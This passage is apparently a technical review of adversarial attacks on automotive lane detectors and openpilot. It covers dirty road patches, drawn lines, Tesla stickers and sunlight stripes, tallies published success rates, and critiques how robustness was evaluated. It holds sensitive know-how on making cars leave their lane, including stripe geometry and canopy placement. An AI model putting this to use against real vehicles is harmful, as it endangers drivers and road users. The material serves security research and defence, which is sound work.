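Recent attack studies have mostly tested other types of detector. *Securing the Lane* (2025) examines defences against patches using SCNN, RESA, ResNet50 and ERFNet. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that shapes the sunlight falling on a road so that bright patches look like lane markings. The study tested CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet, and in simulation the attack caused violations such as lane departures in up to 100% of runs. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues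 (2025) planted hidden triggers in the training data of line-anchor and segmentation detectors, which they say dominate the field because they are accurate and efficient. None of these three studies adds a second curve regressor to Sato and Chen's comparison.

The newer designs would be a good test of the argument from rigidity because they differ in how rigid they are. According to *GFSR*, BézierLaneNet loses accuracy because different parts of its curve interfere with each other. A later detector, BSNet, avoids this by using B-splines, in which moving one control point changes only the nearby part of the line. If rigidity protects a car, one that uses BSNet should be easier to push out of its lane than one that uses BézierLaneNet, provided the two detectors share a backbone and training data.

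## The view that path predictors such as openpilot are safer

Openpilot predicts a path to drive and remembers earlier frames, and the case for path predictors is based mainly on these two features. PolyLaneNet has neither, so its good results may not apply to openpilot, even though Sato and Chen class openpilot as a curve regressor like PolyLaneNet.

Memory of earlier frames could help because a false line that suddenly appears would conflict with them. Predicting a path could help because the prediction does not have to depend on lane lines. It could also use kerbs, other cars and the shape of the road, which a patch leaves unchanged.

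### Why Tesla and openpilot may have chosen their designs

Another argument is based on the detectors that companies use. In the 2021 tests, the drawn line worked least well against PolyLaneNet and SCNN. Sato and Chen classify openpilot's detector as a curve regressor, like PolyLaneNet, and a Tesla Model S used a segmentation detector, like SCNN. Sato and Chen doubt that this match is a coincidence and attribute it to "the careful design choice of the company".

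Sato and Chen tested neither Tesla's network nor openpilot's. Their simulation used openpilot only for steering control and used no Tesla software. They also say openpilot's design has another advantage, that curves take little computation, so the system can run on a smartphone-like device. The dates don't fit well either, because UltraFast and LaneATT, the two detectors that did worst against drawn lines, appeared in 2020, after the Tesla software (2018) and openpilot 0.7.0 (December 2019). The companies may have rejected earlier detectors of the same types, or run their own tests with false lines, but Sato and Chen offer no evidence of either.

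Sato and colleagues tested openpilot 0.7.0 directly, using drawn lines as a baseline for their patch. They marked points 20 cm apart along the near and far edges of the patch area, tried every line that joined a near point to a far one, and kept the most successful. An area 5.4 m wide gives about 780 lines per scenario, compared with 200 trials in the 2021 comparison of detectors.

| Length of the attacked area | Dirty road patch | Drawn line |
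|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 54% |

Short lines hardly affected openpilot, but at 36 m, the length used in the 2021 comparison, the drawn line succeeded in 54% of scenarios. That is close to the targeted rate of 58% for SCNN and well above PolyLaneNet's 30%. However, the search was more thorough than in that comparison, and half the scenarios were on local roads, where a drift of 0.285 m counts as a success. Both differences favour the attacker, so openpilot may still resist drawn lines better than SCNN does, though these figures can't establish that.

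### Stickers in front of a Tesla

In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues attacked the lane detector of a real Tesla Model S running Autopilot software 2018.6.1. They reverse-engineered the software to find where it stored the camera image and the network's output, a 640-by-416 grid of confidence values. They could then add a marking to the image and read the resulting output without knowing the network's weights.

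Their search looked for markings that people would overlook but the network would not. It maximised this ratio:

S = V<sub>lane</sub> / V<sub>perturb</sub>

V<sub>lane</sub> is the total confidence of the false lane line's pixels in the output, and V<sub>perturb</sub> is the total brightness the marking adds to the image. One of the best markings was 1 cm wide and 92 cm long, and it brightened the road by only 12 levels on a scale of 255. It produced a clear lane line where the network had detected none.

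Jing and colleagues then used stickers to make a false lane line at a crossroads, where the real lines stop. The car, steering itself at about 40 km/h, followed the false line and moved 5.1 m sideways into the oncoming lane. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and said that drivers must still pay full attention.

No real line competed with the stickers at the crossroads, and Sato and Chen point out that lane centring is generally not meant for such places. The experiment therefore does not show how the Tesla would have behaved on a marked road. But Tesla seems unlikely to have chosen this detector for its resistance to false lines, since a sticker a tenth as wide as a normal marking could create one. Jing and colleagues describe the detector as over-sensitive. The result also concerns software from 2018, so it is weak evidence about Tesla's current cars.

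### The dirty road patch on three versions of openpilot

Sato and colleagues tested the patch on 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads. They attacked each clip twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right. With their standard pattern, openpilot 0.7.0 left its course in all 80 scenarios, after 0.89 seconds on average. A fainter pattern succeeded in 97.5% of them and took 0.90 seconds.

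In the 80 scenarios, openpilot's memory and predicted path did not prevent the attack. Comparing this result with the white-box patch's 48% targeted success rate against PolyLaneNet does not establish that openpilot is much weaker, because the two tests differed. The openpilot patch used the lane-bending objective, which suits openpilot's view from above, and half of its scenarios had the lower threshold for local roads.

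Older versions of openpilot provide a rough test of memory, because their networks store the past in different ways.

| openpilot version | Weights | Layers | Type of memory | Success rate | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5.9 | 1.6 million | 49 | Simple recurrent layer | 100% | 0.92 s |
| 0.6.6 | 4.2 million | 124 | Gated recurrent unit | 90% | 0.94 s |
| 0.7.0 | About 3.8 million | About 116 | Gated recurrent unit | 100% | 0.89 s |

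A simple recurrent layer tends to rely too much on the latest frames. A gated recurrent unit has extra weights that control how much of the old state it keeps, so it can use a longer history. Version 0.5.9 did no worse than version 0.7.0, although it should have been the easiest to attack if a longer history protected the car.

Version 0.6.6 did better, withstanding the patch in 8 of 80 scenarios, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time if the scenarios were independent. It has the same type of memory as version 0.7.0, so memory type does not explain the difference. Sato and colleagues suspect batch normalisation, a step that keeps the values inside a network within a standard range, because version 0.6.6 has it and version 0.7.0 does not. They note that this contradicts other research, which found that batch normalisation makes networks less robust. The versions' training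 data may also have differed, so the cause remains uncertain.

Patches computed for one version succeeded against the others 63% of the time on average, so the versions clearly share weaknesses. However, an attacker who prints a patch for one version runs some risk that an update to the network will make it fail.

The tests on recorded drives began with the patch only 7 m ahead, so openpilot's memory contained little clean road. In a driving simulator, Sato and colleagues started the car 50 or 100 m before a 70 m patch. At 65 mph, even the shorter approach takes 1.7 seconds. Openpilot 0.6.6 first steered correctly towards the middle of the lane, then swerved left once the patch took effect. The attack succeeded from all 18 starting positions on a simulated highway and a simulated local road. A second or more of mostly clean road was evidently not enough to protect the car, at least in these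 two scenes.

Sato and colleagues also printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with openpilot's own camera. The system output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left with the patch, close to the 23.4° in the digital design, and 0.9° to the right without it. In 12 lighting conditions, the angle with the patch stayed between 20° and 25°. This is good evidence that the patch still works when printed and under different lighting. But the camera stood still, so every frame in memory showed the same view of the patch, and the experiment didn't test how memory affects the output as a car approaches.

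### The predicted path bends as well

A predicted path can correct a false lane line only if the patch does not also distort that path. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traced the effect of the dirty road patch through openpilot's outputs to find where the error arose.

As the car approached the patch, the network's confidence in both lane lines dropped sharply. openpilot weights its outputs by confidence, so the predicted path gained influence. The path also drifted away from the middle of the lane, and the car followed it, even though the path should keep the car on course when confidence in the lane lines is low.

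The weighting can even increase the steering error. Suppose the path normally has 20% of the weight and a patch raises this to 70% by making the lane lines look unreliable. If the path is 40 cm off, its contribution to the error grows from 8 cm to 28 cm.

The patch may not have targeted the predicted path. In the formula that Sato and colleagues published, the attack bends the average of the left and right lane lines. The formula does not include the predicted path. If their code follows the formula, the path bent as a side effect, probably because the same network predicts both the path and the lane lines. A path from a separate network or another sensor might be a better check on the lane lines.

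### Two stripes of sunlight

The 2026 version of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* provides much newer evidence. The attacker sets up a canopy or panel with long slots on private land beside a road. It casts a shadow across the road, and sunlight passing through the slots forms bright stripes within the shadow. These stripes can look like painted lines to a lane detector.

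The researchers chose the stripe's shape with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the better half of its candidates in each round and makes new ones by combining and altering them. Each candidate had a length, width, angle and distance from the real line. Half of its score depended on how much of the stripe the detectors marked as lane line, and half on how many of three detectors it fooled. The three were CLRerNet, a line-anchor detector, and HybridNets and TwinLiteNet, which label pixels.

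Stripes about as wide as ordinary markings, longer than 10 m and less than 15° off the direction of the lane misled all three detectors. The stripes that misled HybridNets were mostly close to the centre line or the kerb. Of 2,000 different stripes, 20% fooled TwinLiteNet, 13% CLRerNet and 11% HybridNets. Reducing the contrast between those stripes and the surrounding shadow removed 84% to 99% of the false lines, while the same change to another piece of road had much less effect, so the contrast is a main cause of the error.

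openpilot 0.9.5 took no part in this search, so its results show how well an attack developed on lane detectors transfers to a path predictor. The researchers ran it in a simulator in three scenes: a left turn, a two-way street and a road with a shoulder. A single stripe was not enough. openpilot took it for a lane line, but the car soon went back to following the real lane or the kerb. The researchers then added a second stripe parallel to the first, and the car drove between the two as if they marked a lane. With stripes 35 m long, the average success rate was 93%, which corresponds to 14 of the 15 combinations of scene and speed. Shorter stripes succeeded less often, and higher speeds generally called for longer ones.

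The failure of the single-stripe attack is probably the best evidence in openpilot's favour, since a path predictor that can fall back on the kerb has some protection against one false line. A simpler explanation is that if one detected line veers off and the other is correct, the midpoint veers by only half as much, whichever network found the lines. Two parallel stripes remove that protection because both edges of the lane then point the wrong way. The study did not test CLRerNet or TwinLiteNet steering the same car past a single stripe, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

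The physical tests show that real light can produce the effect. The researchers moved a Comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot, along a model road 1.65 m long. It first detected a stripe as a lane line after 63.5 cm when the stripes were dim (about 40 lux), and after 10 cm when they were bright (about 757 lux). The researchers then fitted the device to a Honda Civic, and the car followed two stripes about 18.5 m long into cardboard barriers.

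The Civic drive is weaker evidence than it sounds. The two painted lines were only 1.6 m apart, which is less than half the width of a normal highway lane and narrower than the car. openpilot may have stopped following such a narrow lane more readily than it would a real one. The study also gives no success rate for repeated drives.

Drivers might not notice the attack and intervene. In one study, 60 participants watched simulated drives and failed to report the stripes in 80% of attack trials in clear weather and 85% on a wet road. They also raised an alarm in 14% of clear-weather trials without an attack, so some of their reports in the attack trials were probably false alarms too. Sunlight limits the attack more than drivers do. At five American locations, the sun was strong enough and the shadow of a canopy 10 m up was long enough for typically 9% to 17% of daylight hours.

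### How much memory can filter out

The shadow study also tested tracking over time, but on the three lane detectors rather than openpilot. It added a Kalman filter, which predicts each line's position from earlier frames and corrects the prediction with every new detection. The filter blocked 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lines that had previously fooled the detectors. Extreme image compression blocked 39% to 45%, and blurring or added noise blocked almost none.

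Tracking was therefore the best defence in that study, which gives some support for building memory into the design. But even with tracking, the software accepted a third or more of the false lines, and the study did not measure whether a car left its lane.

A simple calculation shows why memory has limits. Suppose a tracker gives each new frame a weight of 10% and keeps 90% of its previous estimate. After n frames of a steady false line, the false position has this share of the estimate:

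1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>

The tracker's output includes 10% of a constant error after one frame, 65% after 10 frames (half a second at openpilot's rate), and 88% after 20 frames. The tracker therefore filters out most of a brief error but only delays a lasting one, which is the kind a patch or stripe on the road is designed to cause.

Memory would have to delay the dirty road patch by more than 1.6 seconds to defeat it on timing alone, because the patch needed about 0.9 seconds against openpilot 0.7.0 and an attack has 2.5 seconds to succeed. At 45 mph the car travels 32 m in 1.6 seconds, so a model with such slow memory would also react late to a real bend. Memory should help most against short patterns, because the car passes them before the error builds up. The low success rates for short drawn lines fit this idea, but a short line has less time to steer the car even if the model has no memory.

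### Acting on the model's own uncertainty

The drop in confidence that Jiao and colleagues observed did not protect openpilot, but it signals the attack, and they used it to trigger a defence. The defence also needs a measure of how wrong the detected lines might be.

openpilot's network already outputs an uncertainty for each lane point, which mainly covers noise in the image. Jiao and colleagues add the uncertainty of the model itself. They run the network 20 times on the same image, switching off some of its internal units at random each time, and measure how much the answers differ:

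σ²<sub>model</sub> = (1/T) · Σ<sub>t</sub> (μ<sub>t</sub> − μ̄)²

T is the number of runs, μ<sub>t</sub> is the position of a lane point in run t, and μ̄ is its average over all runs. The total variance is σ²<sub>model</sub> + σ²<sub>data</sub>. If image noise has a standard deviation of 30 cm and the variation between runs has one of 40 cm, the total standard deviation is 50 cm.

When the overall confidence falls below a threshold, the system changes how it drives:

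1. It looks through the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds, and uses the lane prediction with the highest confidence.
2. It moves both lane lines inwards by their uncertainty and plans a path between them, giving more weight to the more certain line. It blends this with openpilot's usual path, whose share shrinks as confidence falls.
3. The steering controller treats the narrowed lane as the space available.
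4. The car brakes.

In a simulator, Jiao and colleagues placed patches at three distances and varied how much of each patch the pattern could cover. The original openpilot drifted 0.8 to 1.2 m, enough to leave the lane. With the defence it drifted 0.1 to 0.4 m. Braking may explain part of this reduction, since a slower car drifts less far in the same time. It does not explain all of it, because the deviation still fell by about 67% on a recorded highway drive, where the speed could not change.

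These results are better than those for simpler defences. Sato and colleagues had tried five ways of processing the image, including compression, blurring and added noise. At settings that left normal driving intact, their patch still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

However, Jiao and colleagues tested the defence only against patches made with the original optimisation method, and they describe no version of the attack adapted to their changes. An attacker with full access could optimise a patch to keep the confidence high while still bending the lane lines. If the confidence never fell below the threshold, the defence would not start, and the car would drive with the original openpilot. Adding this goal might make the patch weaker or more conspicuous, or it might make little difference. The reported experiments don't show which.

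The stored frames also offer only brief protection. They span 0.35 seconds, or 7 m of road at the simulated speed of 20 m/s, so once the car has been on the patch for longer than that, all seven frames show it. False alarms are another concern because the response includes hard braking. Jiao and colleagues found that confidence stayed fairly stable on clean roads, but they report no false-alarm rate for worn or hidden markings, where confidence might fall without any attack.

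### Tests that bypass the network

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested openpilot 0.9.7 in six simulated traffic situations, with the car travelling at 50 mph. The tests added automatic emergency braking, limits on the commands sent to the car, and a simulated driver who normally reacts after 2.5 seconds. Attacks that moved the car sideways remained hard to stop, although very alert drivers prevented many more accidents.

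But Chen and colleagues imitated a road patch in these tests by changing the network's output directly, so the network never received an image of one. They altered the desired curvature (one divided by the radius of the turn) by amounts taken from earlier attack papers. The simulated car would have swerved just the same even if the network in version 0.9.7 had been immune to every possible patch. The study can therefore show which safety features help after the network has failed, but not how easily a patch makes it fail.

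Sato and colleagues also replaced the network's output when they fed a simulated attack into a real car, so their experiment doesn't test the network's robustness either. The results are still worrying evidence about the car's safety features. At about 28 mph, the car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all 10 trials. The forward collision warning sounded in five of them, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the emergency braking never triggered.

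### The current model and other driving agents

openpilot's model has changed far more since these attacks than it did between versions 0.5.9 and 0.7.0. *Lao Siji* describes a recent one called Cinque. A vision encoder with 352.9 million weights turns the images into features. A transformer with 16.2 million weights, including the part that outputs the driving plan, combines the features over time. Another 12.5 million weights produce further outputs, such as the position of the car in front. In total, Cinque is about a hundred times as large as the network in version 0.7.0.

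Version 0.7.0 carried forward 512 numbers that could in principle hold information from any time in the past. Cinque instead has eight pairs of frames spaced 0.2 seconds apart, which give it far more detail about the recent past but nothing older than 1.4 seconds. At 45 mph, a car covers about 28 m in that time, so a 36 m patch could appear in every frame available to the model.

The patch and shadow attacks described here targeted openpilot versions up to 0.9.5, and their success rates cannot be assumed to apply to Cinque. Its size and training may have made it more robust, or the attacks may bend its planned path as they did in the older versions. The 63% transfer rate between early versions is also a poor guide to how Cinque would respond, because those networks were much more similar to each other than any of them is to Cinque.

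*Lao Siji* describes a training method that might make a path predictor more robust. It keeps Cinque's vision encoder fixed and retrains the path-planning layers on simulated situations in which the car has already strayed. In one example, the car is 1.2 m outside its proper course in a turn, and the model learns a path back. In a test of 433 scenes, the car left the road or its route in 16, compared with 56 for a version trained only on recorded human driving. An attack on lane centring works by building up small deviations, so a model that corrects them well could be harder to push out of its lane. But the model can steer back only if it still locates the lane correctly, and a patch that corrupts the encoder's features might prevent that. Because the encoder is unchanged, a patch computed against it in Cinque might also work on the retrained model.

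There is little reason to think that predicting a path is enough protection, because patterns on the road have misled other driving networks that do not need to detect lane lines to choose a course. The shadow study cites 2019 work in which Boloor and colleagues added black lines to the road and changed the course of end-to-end driving models, which go directly from camera images to driving decisions. The optimised patch in *Off the Rails* worked against all four trajectory planners on the paper's single recorded drive.

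## Whether curve regressors resist patches or were attacked too weakly

PolyLaneNet had the lowest attack success rate under all three attacks in 2021. Each rate came from a search for a misleading pattern or line, so a low rate can mean either that PolyLaneNet resists attacks or that the search missed effective ones. These rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, but Sato and Chen also tried each attack on the three detectors it was not made for, and those results help distinguish the two.

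### Why a failed search proves little

One working patch shows that an attacker can mislead a detector. Showing that no attacker can would require ruling out every possible patch, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A measured success rate is therefore only a lower limit on what the best possible attack would achieve, and the gap may differ between detectors. If it were 5 points for LaneATT and 40 for PolyLaneNet, the published ranking would mostly reflect how well researchers searched for patches against each detector.

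Researchers testing defences for image classifiers have often mistaken the failure of a weak attack for robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine published defences and found that seven seemed robust only because their gradients gave an attacker no useful direction. Better attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of on/off values. Its designers also trained the network on attacked images, and it still classified 80% of test images correctly under their own white-box attack. Accuracy dropped to 67% on images altered to fool a different network, which was suspicious because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one working on a substitute. Athalye and colleagues then used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, and accuracy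 fell to 30%, lower than that of a similarly trained network without the encoding.

An attack can also fail because the score it tries to raise is a poor guide to success. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen later defences, although the designers of nearly all of them had tested attacks adapted to their defence. Several of the designers' attacks used such a score, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed.

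Unlike the broken defences, PolyLaneNet was not designed to resist attacks, and it has no component meant to disrupt gradients. Their failure is a reason to check PolyLaneNet's results, but it is not evidence that those results are wrong.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such tests, includes two checks that apply here:

- An attack made on another model should succeed less often than a white-box attack made on the target itself.
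- A black-box attack should succeed less often than a white-box attack, because an attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box search instead.

If either check fails, the white-box search has probably missed something. Passing both is weaker evidence that it missed nothing. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs researchers commonly look for do not catch every case of unusable gradients.

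### Attacks made on one detector and used on another

Sato and Chen report untargeted success rates for every pairing of detectors, all from the same 40 scenarios. Each row of the table shows one set of attacks, and each column shows the detector steering the car.

| Attack | Made on | LaneATT | SCNN | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box patch | LaneATT | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% |
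| White-box patch | SCNN | 88% | 98% | 88% | 78% |
| White-box patch | UltraFast | 73% | 78% | 90% | 48% |
| White-box patch | PolyLaneNet | 95% | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Black-box patch | LaneATT | 88% | 73% | 75% | 38% |
| Black-box patch | SCNN | 95% | 75% | 78% | 38% |
| Black-box patch | UltraFast | 93% | 80% | 48% | 38% |
| Black-box patch | PolyLaneNet | 95% | 75% | 65% | 43% |
| Drawn line | LaneATT | 95% | 73% | 90% | 90% |
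| Drawn line | SCNN | 85% | 70% | 83% | 70% |
| Drawn line | UltraFast | 90% | 83% | 93% | 63% |
| Drawn line | PolyLaneNet | 58% | 53% | 48% | 48% |

These figures come from the 2022 workshop version. The 2021 preprint differs only in the disputed figure for UltraFast under its own black-box patches, which is 93% in the preprint's transfer chart.

PolyLaneNet fails the transfer check under two of the three attacks. White-box patches made on LaneATT diverted it in 88% of scenarios, compared with 78% for patches made on PolyLaneNet itself. Drawn lines made on LaneATT diverted it in 90% of scenarios, compared with 48% for lines made on PolyLaneNet. Lines made on SCNN and UltraFast also diverted it more often than lines made on PolyLaneNet did.

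The drawn-line result is hard to explain unless the attack on PolyLaneNet was weak. Against PolyLaneNet, lines made on LaneATT succeeded in 36 scenarios and lines made on PolyLaneNet itself in 19, so in at least 17 scenarios LaneATT's line worked and PolyLaneNet's did not. Both searches could choose any line in the same area and range of widths, so in those scenarios the search on PolyLaneNet could have found a working line but returned a different one.

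The lines the search found using PolyLaneNet worked badly on every detector, including PolyLaneNet itself. They diverted the other detectors in only 48% to 58% of scenarios, while lines made on LaneATT diverted every detector in at least 73%. This suggests that the search did not find lines that exploited some peculiarity of PolyLaneNet, since those should have worked well on PolyLaneNet and badly elsewhere.

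Sato and Chen conclude that PolyLaneNet is vulnerable to drawn lines too, but that its robustness "makes it more difficult to generate attacks". The figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which the attack was badly suited to PolyLaneNet. There are two ways that could have happened:

- The optimiser may have failed to find the lines with the best score. It tried only 200 lines in each scenario.
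- The score may have been misleading. The expected road center can improve when a lane line disappears, so the search may have favoured lines that erased a real marking over lines that would have steered the car.

Scoring the lines made on LaneATT with PolyLaneNet's formula would take little compute and could distinguish these explanations. If those lines score better than the ones the PolyLaneNet search chose, the optimiser failed to find the better lines. If they score worse and still steer the car off course, the score was a poor measure of the attack's effect, and a longer search would not have helped.

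The white-box patch is a weaker case because the difference between 88% and 78% is only four scenarios and may have another cause. If LaneATT's scores were on a larger scale, the penalty for visible changes would have limited its patches less, and they might work better on PolyLaneNet partly because they are more conspicuous. The drawn-line attack has no such penalty.

PolyLaneNet passes the other check, since its own white-box patches succeeded in 78% of scenarios and its own black-box patches in 43%. On LaneATT and UltraFast, drawn lines had higher targeted success rates than white-box patches. Sato and Chen suggest that the gradient methods got stuck in local minima, where no small change to the pattern improves the score. They may be right, but the comparison is not a fair test of the white-box search, because a patch has to stay darker than the real lane lines and so could not have included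 a white line however well the attack searched.

Searches were weak for other detectors as well as PolyLaneNet. Each of the four detectors did worse under an attack made for another detector than under its own in at least one part of the table. For instance, black-box patches made on SCNN diverted LaneATT in 95% of scenarios, compared with 88% for patches made on LaneATT itself. PolyLaneNet's drawn lines still fail the transfer check most clearly, because the only comparable gap, for black-box patches on UltraFast, depends on the disputed 48%.

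### Ranking the detectors by the best attack available

An attacker can use whichever attack works best, wherever it came from, so a fairer ranking uses the highest success rate in each column of the transfer table. Sato and Chen do not publish such a ranking, so the one below is calculated from their figures.

| Highest untargeted success rate | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
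| LaneATT | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| SCNN | 98% | 80% | 83% |
| UltraFast | 93% | 78% (93% in the preprint) | 93% |
| PolyLaneNet | 88% | 43% | 90% |

PolyLaneNet is still the hardest to divert with the white-box patch, but its lead over LaneATT and SCNN shrinks from 20 points to 10. SCNN does best against the drawn line. PolyLaneNet keeps a large lead only against the black-box patch.

The smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. White-box patches made on the target detector itself succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios against PolyLaneNet and 39 against LaneATT. Two equally vulnerable detectors would differ by that much only about 1% of the time. With patches from the best source for each detector, the counts are 35 and 39, a gap that would arise about 20% of the time. SCNN's first place under the drawn line could also be due to chance, since even the widest gap in that column, 33 successes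 against 38, would arise about 15% of the time. These estimates treat the scenarios as independent, which is not quite true.

The best single source is still not the strongest attack that the published experiments contain. An attacker who knows the road can choose a different source for each scenario. Let f<sub>a</sub>(s) be 1 if the attack made on detector a succeeds in scenario s, and 0 if it fails. Then:

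max<sub>a</sub> (1/40) Σ<sub>s</sub> f<sub>a</sub>(s) ≤ (1/40) Σ<sub>s</sub> max<sub>a</sub> f<sub>a</sub>(s)

The left side is the best single source, as in the table. The right side takes the best attack in each scenario, as Athalye and colleagues and the 2019 checklist recommend. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its method for testing image classifiers on the same principle.

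The difference could be large. Drawn lines made on UltraFast diverted SCNN in 33 scenarios, and lines made on LaneATT diverted it in 29. The combined rate would be 100% if LaneATT's lines worked in the seven scenarios where UltraFast's failed, and 83% if they worked only where UltraFast's did. The published totals don't show how much the two sets of successes overlap, so SCNN's lead under the drawn line might disappear as well.

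The transfer results don't settle the ranking either, because they cover only untargeted success. PolyLaneNet could still be the hardest detector to push to a side the attacker chooses.

Finally, rates of 88% to 98% leave little room for differences between detectors. A patch 36 m long may be big enough to divert almost any detector of that period, and a smaller one might reveal differences again. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings of image classifiers depend heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. When they varied this limit, 17 defences on one benchmark moved at least five places in the ranking.

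### Evidence that some of the resistance is real

PolyLaneNet looks more resistant when the transfer table is compared across its rows than down its columns, as it has been so far. Each row shows results for the same patterns on all four detectors, so a poor search for those patterns affects every figure in the row. PolyLaneNet has the lowest attack success rate, or ties for the lowest, in 11 of the 12 rows. In the other row, lines made on LaneATT diverted SCNN less often than PolyLaneNet.

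The most telling evidence comes from the white-box patches made on PolyLaneNet, which diverted the other detectors in 85% to 95% of scenarios but PolyLaneNet itself in only 78%. The search evidently produced strong patterns, so a weak attack does not easily explain PolyLaneNet's lower rate. This suggests that the white-box result reflects a real difference, at least for patterns of this kind, while the drawn-line result mostly does not.

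PolyLaneNet usually withstands a given attack better than the other detectors, as the rows show, but the columns show that it has a small lead or none under the worst attack anyone has tried. The columns matter more for someone worried about a deliberate attacker, because an attacker will not pick a pattern at random.

Doubling the number of search iterations for the black-box patch raised targeted success against PolyLaneNet only from 25% to 27.5%, which also supports the view that the model resists patches. The 2019 checklist recommends this test, and the result is good evidence that running the same search for longer would have achieved little.

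Doubling the iterations doesn't rule out that a better search would succeed, however. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) describes six ways an attack can fail, and only one is too few iterations. An optimiser can also settle in a flat region where no nearby change helps, and doubling the iterations would leave it there. The success rate also misses partial progress. If the extra iterations moved a car from 0.3 m off course to 0.6 m, the attack would still count as a failure. The check also covered only the black-box patch, although the signs of a weak attack on PolyLaneNet appear with the white-box patch and the drawn line.

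The search was also not especially long. Its 400 iterations amount to 40,000 trial patterns, and the checklist notes that black-box attacks on image classifiers may need more than 100,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues describe one network whose output was so erratic that ordinary gradients were useless. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at every step, and accuracy under attack fell from the 50% its designers had reported to 0.16%. Nothing suggests that PolyLaneNet's output is that erratic, but a noisy estimate from 100 samples could hide a good deal of vulnerability.

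The black-box results also favor PolyLaneNet, but probably only weakly. Patches made on each of the other three detectors diverted it in only 38% of scenarios, while the same patches diverted LaneATT in 88% or more. However, Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a vulnerable network could easily produce a figure like 38%.

By that standard, the high figures in the table are unusual. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested seven networks that label the pixels of street scenes, and concluded that a patch made for one may leave another entirely unaffected. Lane attacks may transfer better because all four detectors were trained on the same TuSimple images, and because the patch fills the whole lane. A drawn line also looks like the markings every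 lane detector is trained to find.

Black-box patches from every source diverted LaneATT in 88% to 95% of scenarios, so perhaps almost any pattern of that size would. Sato and Chen report no test with a plain grey patch or a random pattern, which would have settled this question. If LaneATT also fails under a random pattern, its results are weak evidence of how well attacks transfer.

### What a hard search is worth

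If PolyLaneNet is as easy to mislead as the others once an attacker has the right pattern, and that pattern is merely hard to find, Athalye and colleagues would not call it robust. They hold that a defence gains nothing by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one. This seems right for road patches, because the attacker computes the pattern once, in advance, and can spend days on it.

Difficulty still matters to an attacker who can query the detector but has no similar model to practise on. That attacker would have success rates like the 43% for black-box patches and 48% for drawn lines, instead of 90%. But this protection only holds if the attacker lacks a substitute, and LaneATT's weights are free to download. A carmaker's network, trained on private recordings, may differ more from any public detector than these four do from each other. Even so, patches made for one early version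 of openpilot worked on another 63% of the time.

### A test that could settle the question

A stronger test would need few new techniques. Most of its parts come from the guidance on image classifiers or from earlier work on lane detectors:

- **Start from the attacks that already work.** The search on PolyLaneNet should begin with the patch or line made on LaneATT and keep the best result it finds. Judged by how far the car moves, it then cannot do worse than the borrowed attack. It should also run from several random starting points; the 2019 checklist mentions at least ten.
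- **Score the drive itself.** A black-box search doesn't need gradients, so it can rank lines by how far they move the simulated car and skip the expected road center altogether.
- **Try every line on a grid.** Sato and colleagues did this for openpilot with about 780 lines per scenario. A grid search cannot get stuck, and it gives every detector the same treatment.
- **Remove the limits on appearance.** If the patch may be any colour and may cover the real lane lines, success should approach 100% on every detector. If it stays low on PolyLaneNet, the search is broken.
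- **Include harmless patches.** A plain patch and a random one would show how much of each success rate has nothing to do with optimisation.
- **Vary the size.** Success rates for patches from, say, 6 m to 36 m long would show whether the ranking holds when attacks are weaker.
- **Report the best attack in each scenario,** for targeted and untargeted success separately.

Running the attack for the same number of iterations on every detector would not by itself make the comparison fair, because a budget that is ample for LaneATT may be too small for PolyLaneNet. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists uneven computing budgets among the common causes of misleading results. It would be better to continue the attack on each detector until the car's deviation stops growing, and then to try a different kind of search.

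The grid of drawn lines is probably the best place to begin, because PolyLaneNet's lead looks most doubtful there. With 780 lines, 40 scenarios and 50 frames per drive, each detector would process 1.56 million images. At 100 images a second, that would take just over four hours, plus the time needed to redraw the frames. SCNN would need about 58 hours at the 7.5 images a second that Qin and colleagues measured. Other researchers could use the code and data that Sato and Chen released in 2022 to run the comparison on more roads than the original covered.

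## Whether the output format or something else explains the differences

Even if the gaps between the four detectors are not just the result of weak attacks, something other than output format may explain them. Sato and Chen tested one network per output format, each with its own backbone and training procedure. PolyLaneNet, for example, uses an EfficientNet backbone and LaneATT uses a ResNet-34, so the published results alone cannot show whether a difference between them comes from the output format or the backbone.

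The output format alone doesn't tell us much about vulnerability either. *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (2026) describes curve regressors as generally less stable than row-anchor and line-anchor detectors, yet PolyLaneNet was the hardest of the four to push off course. Each possible cause has to be checked separately.

### Backbone, image size and training

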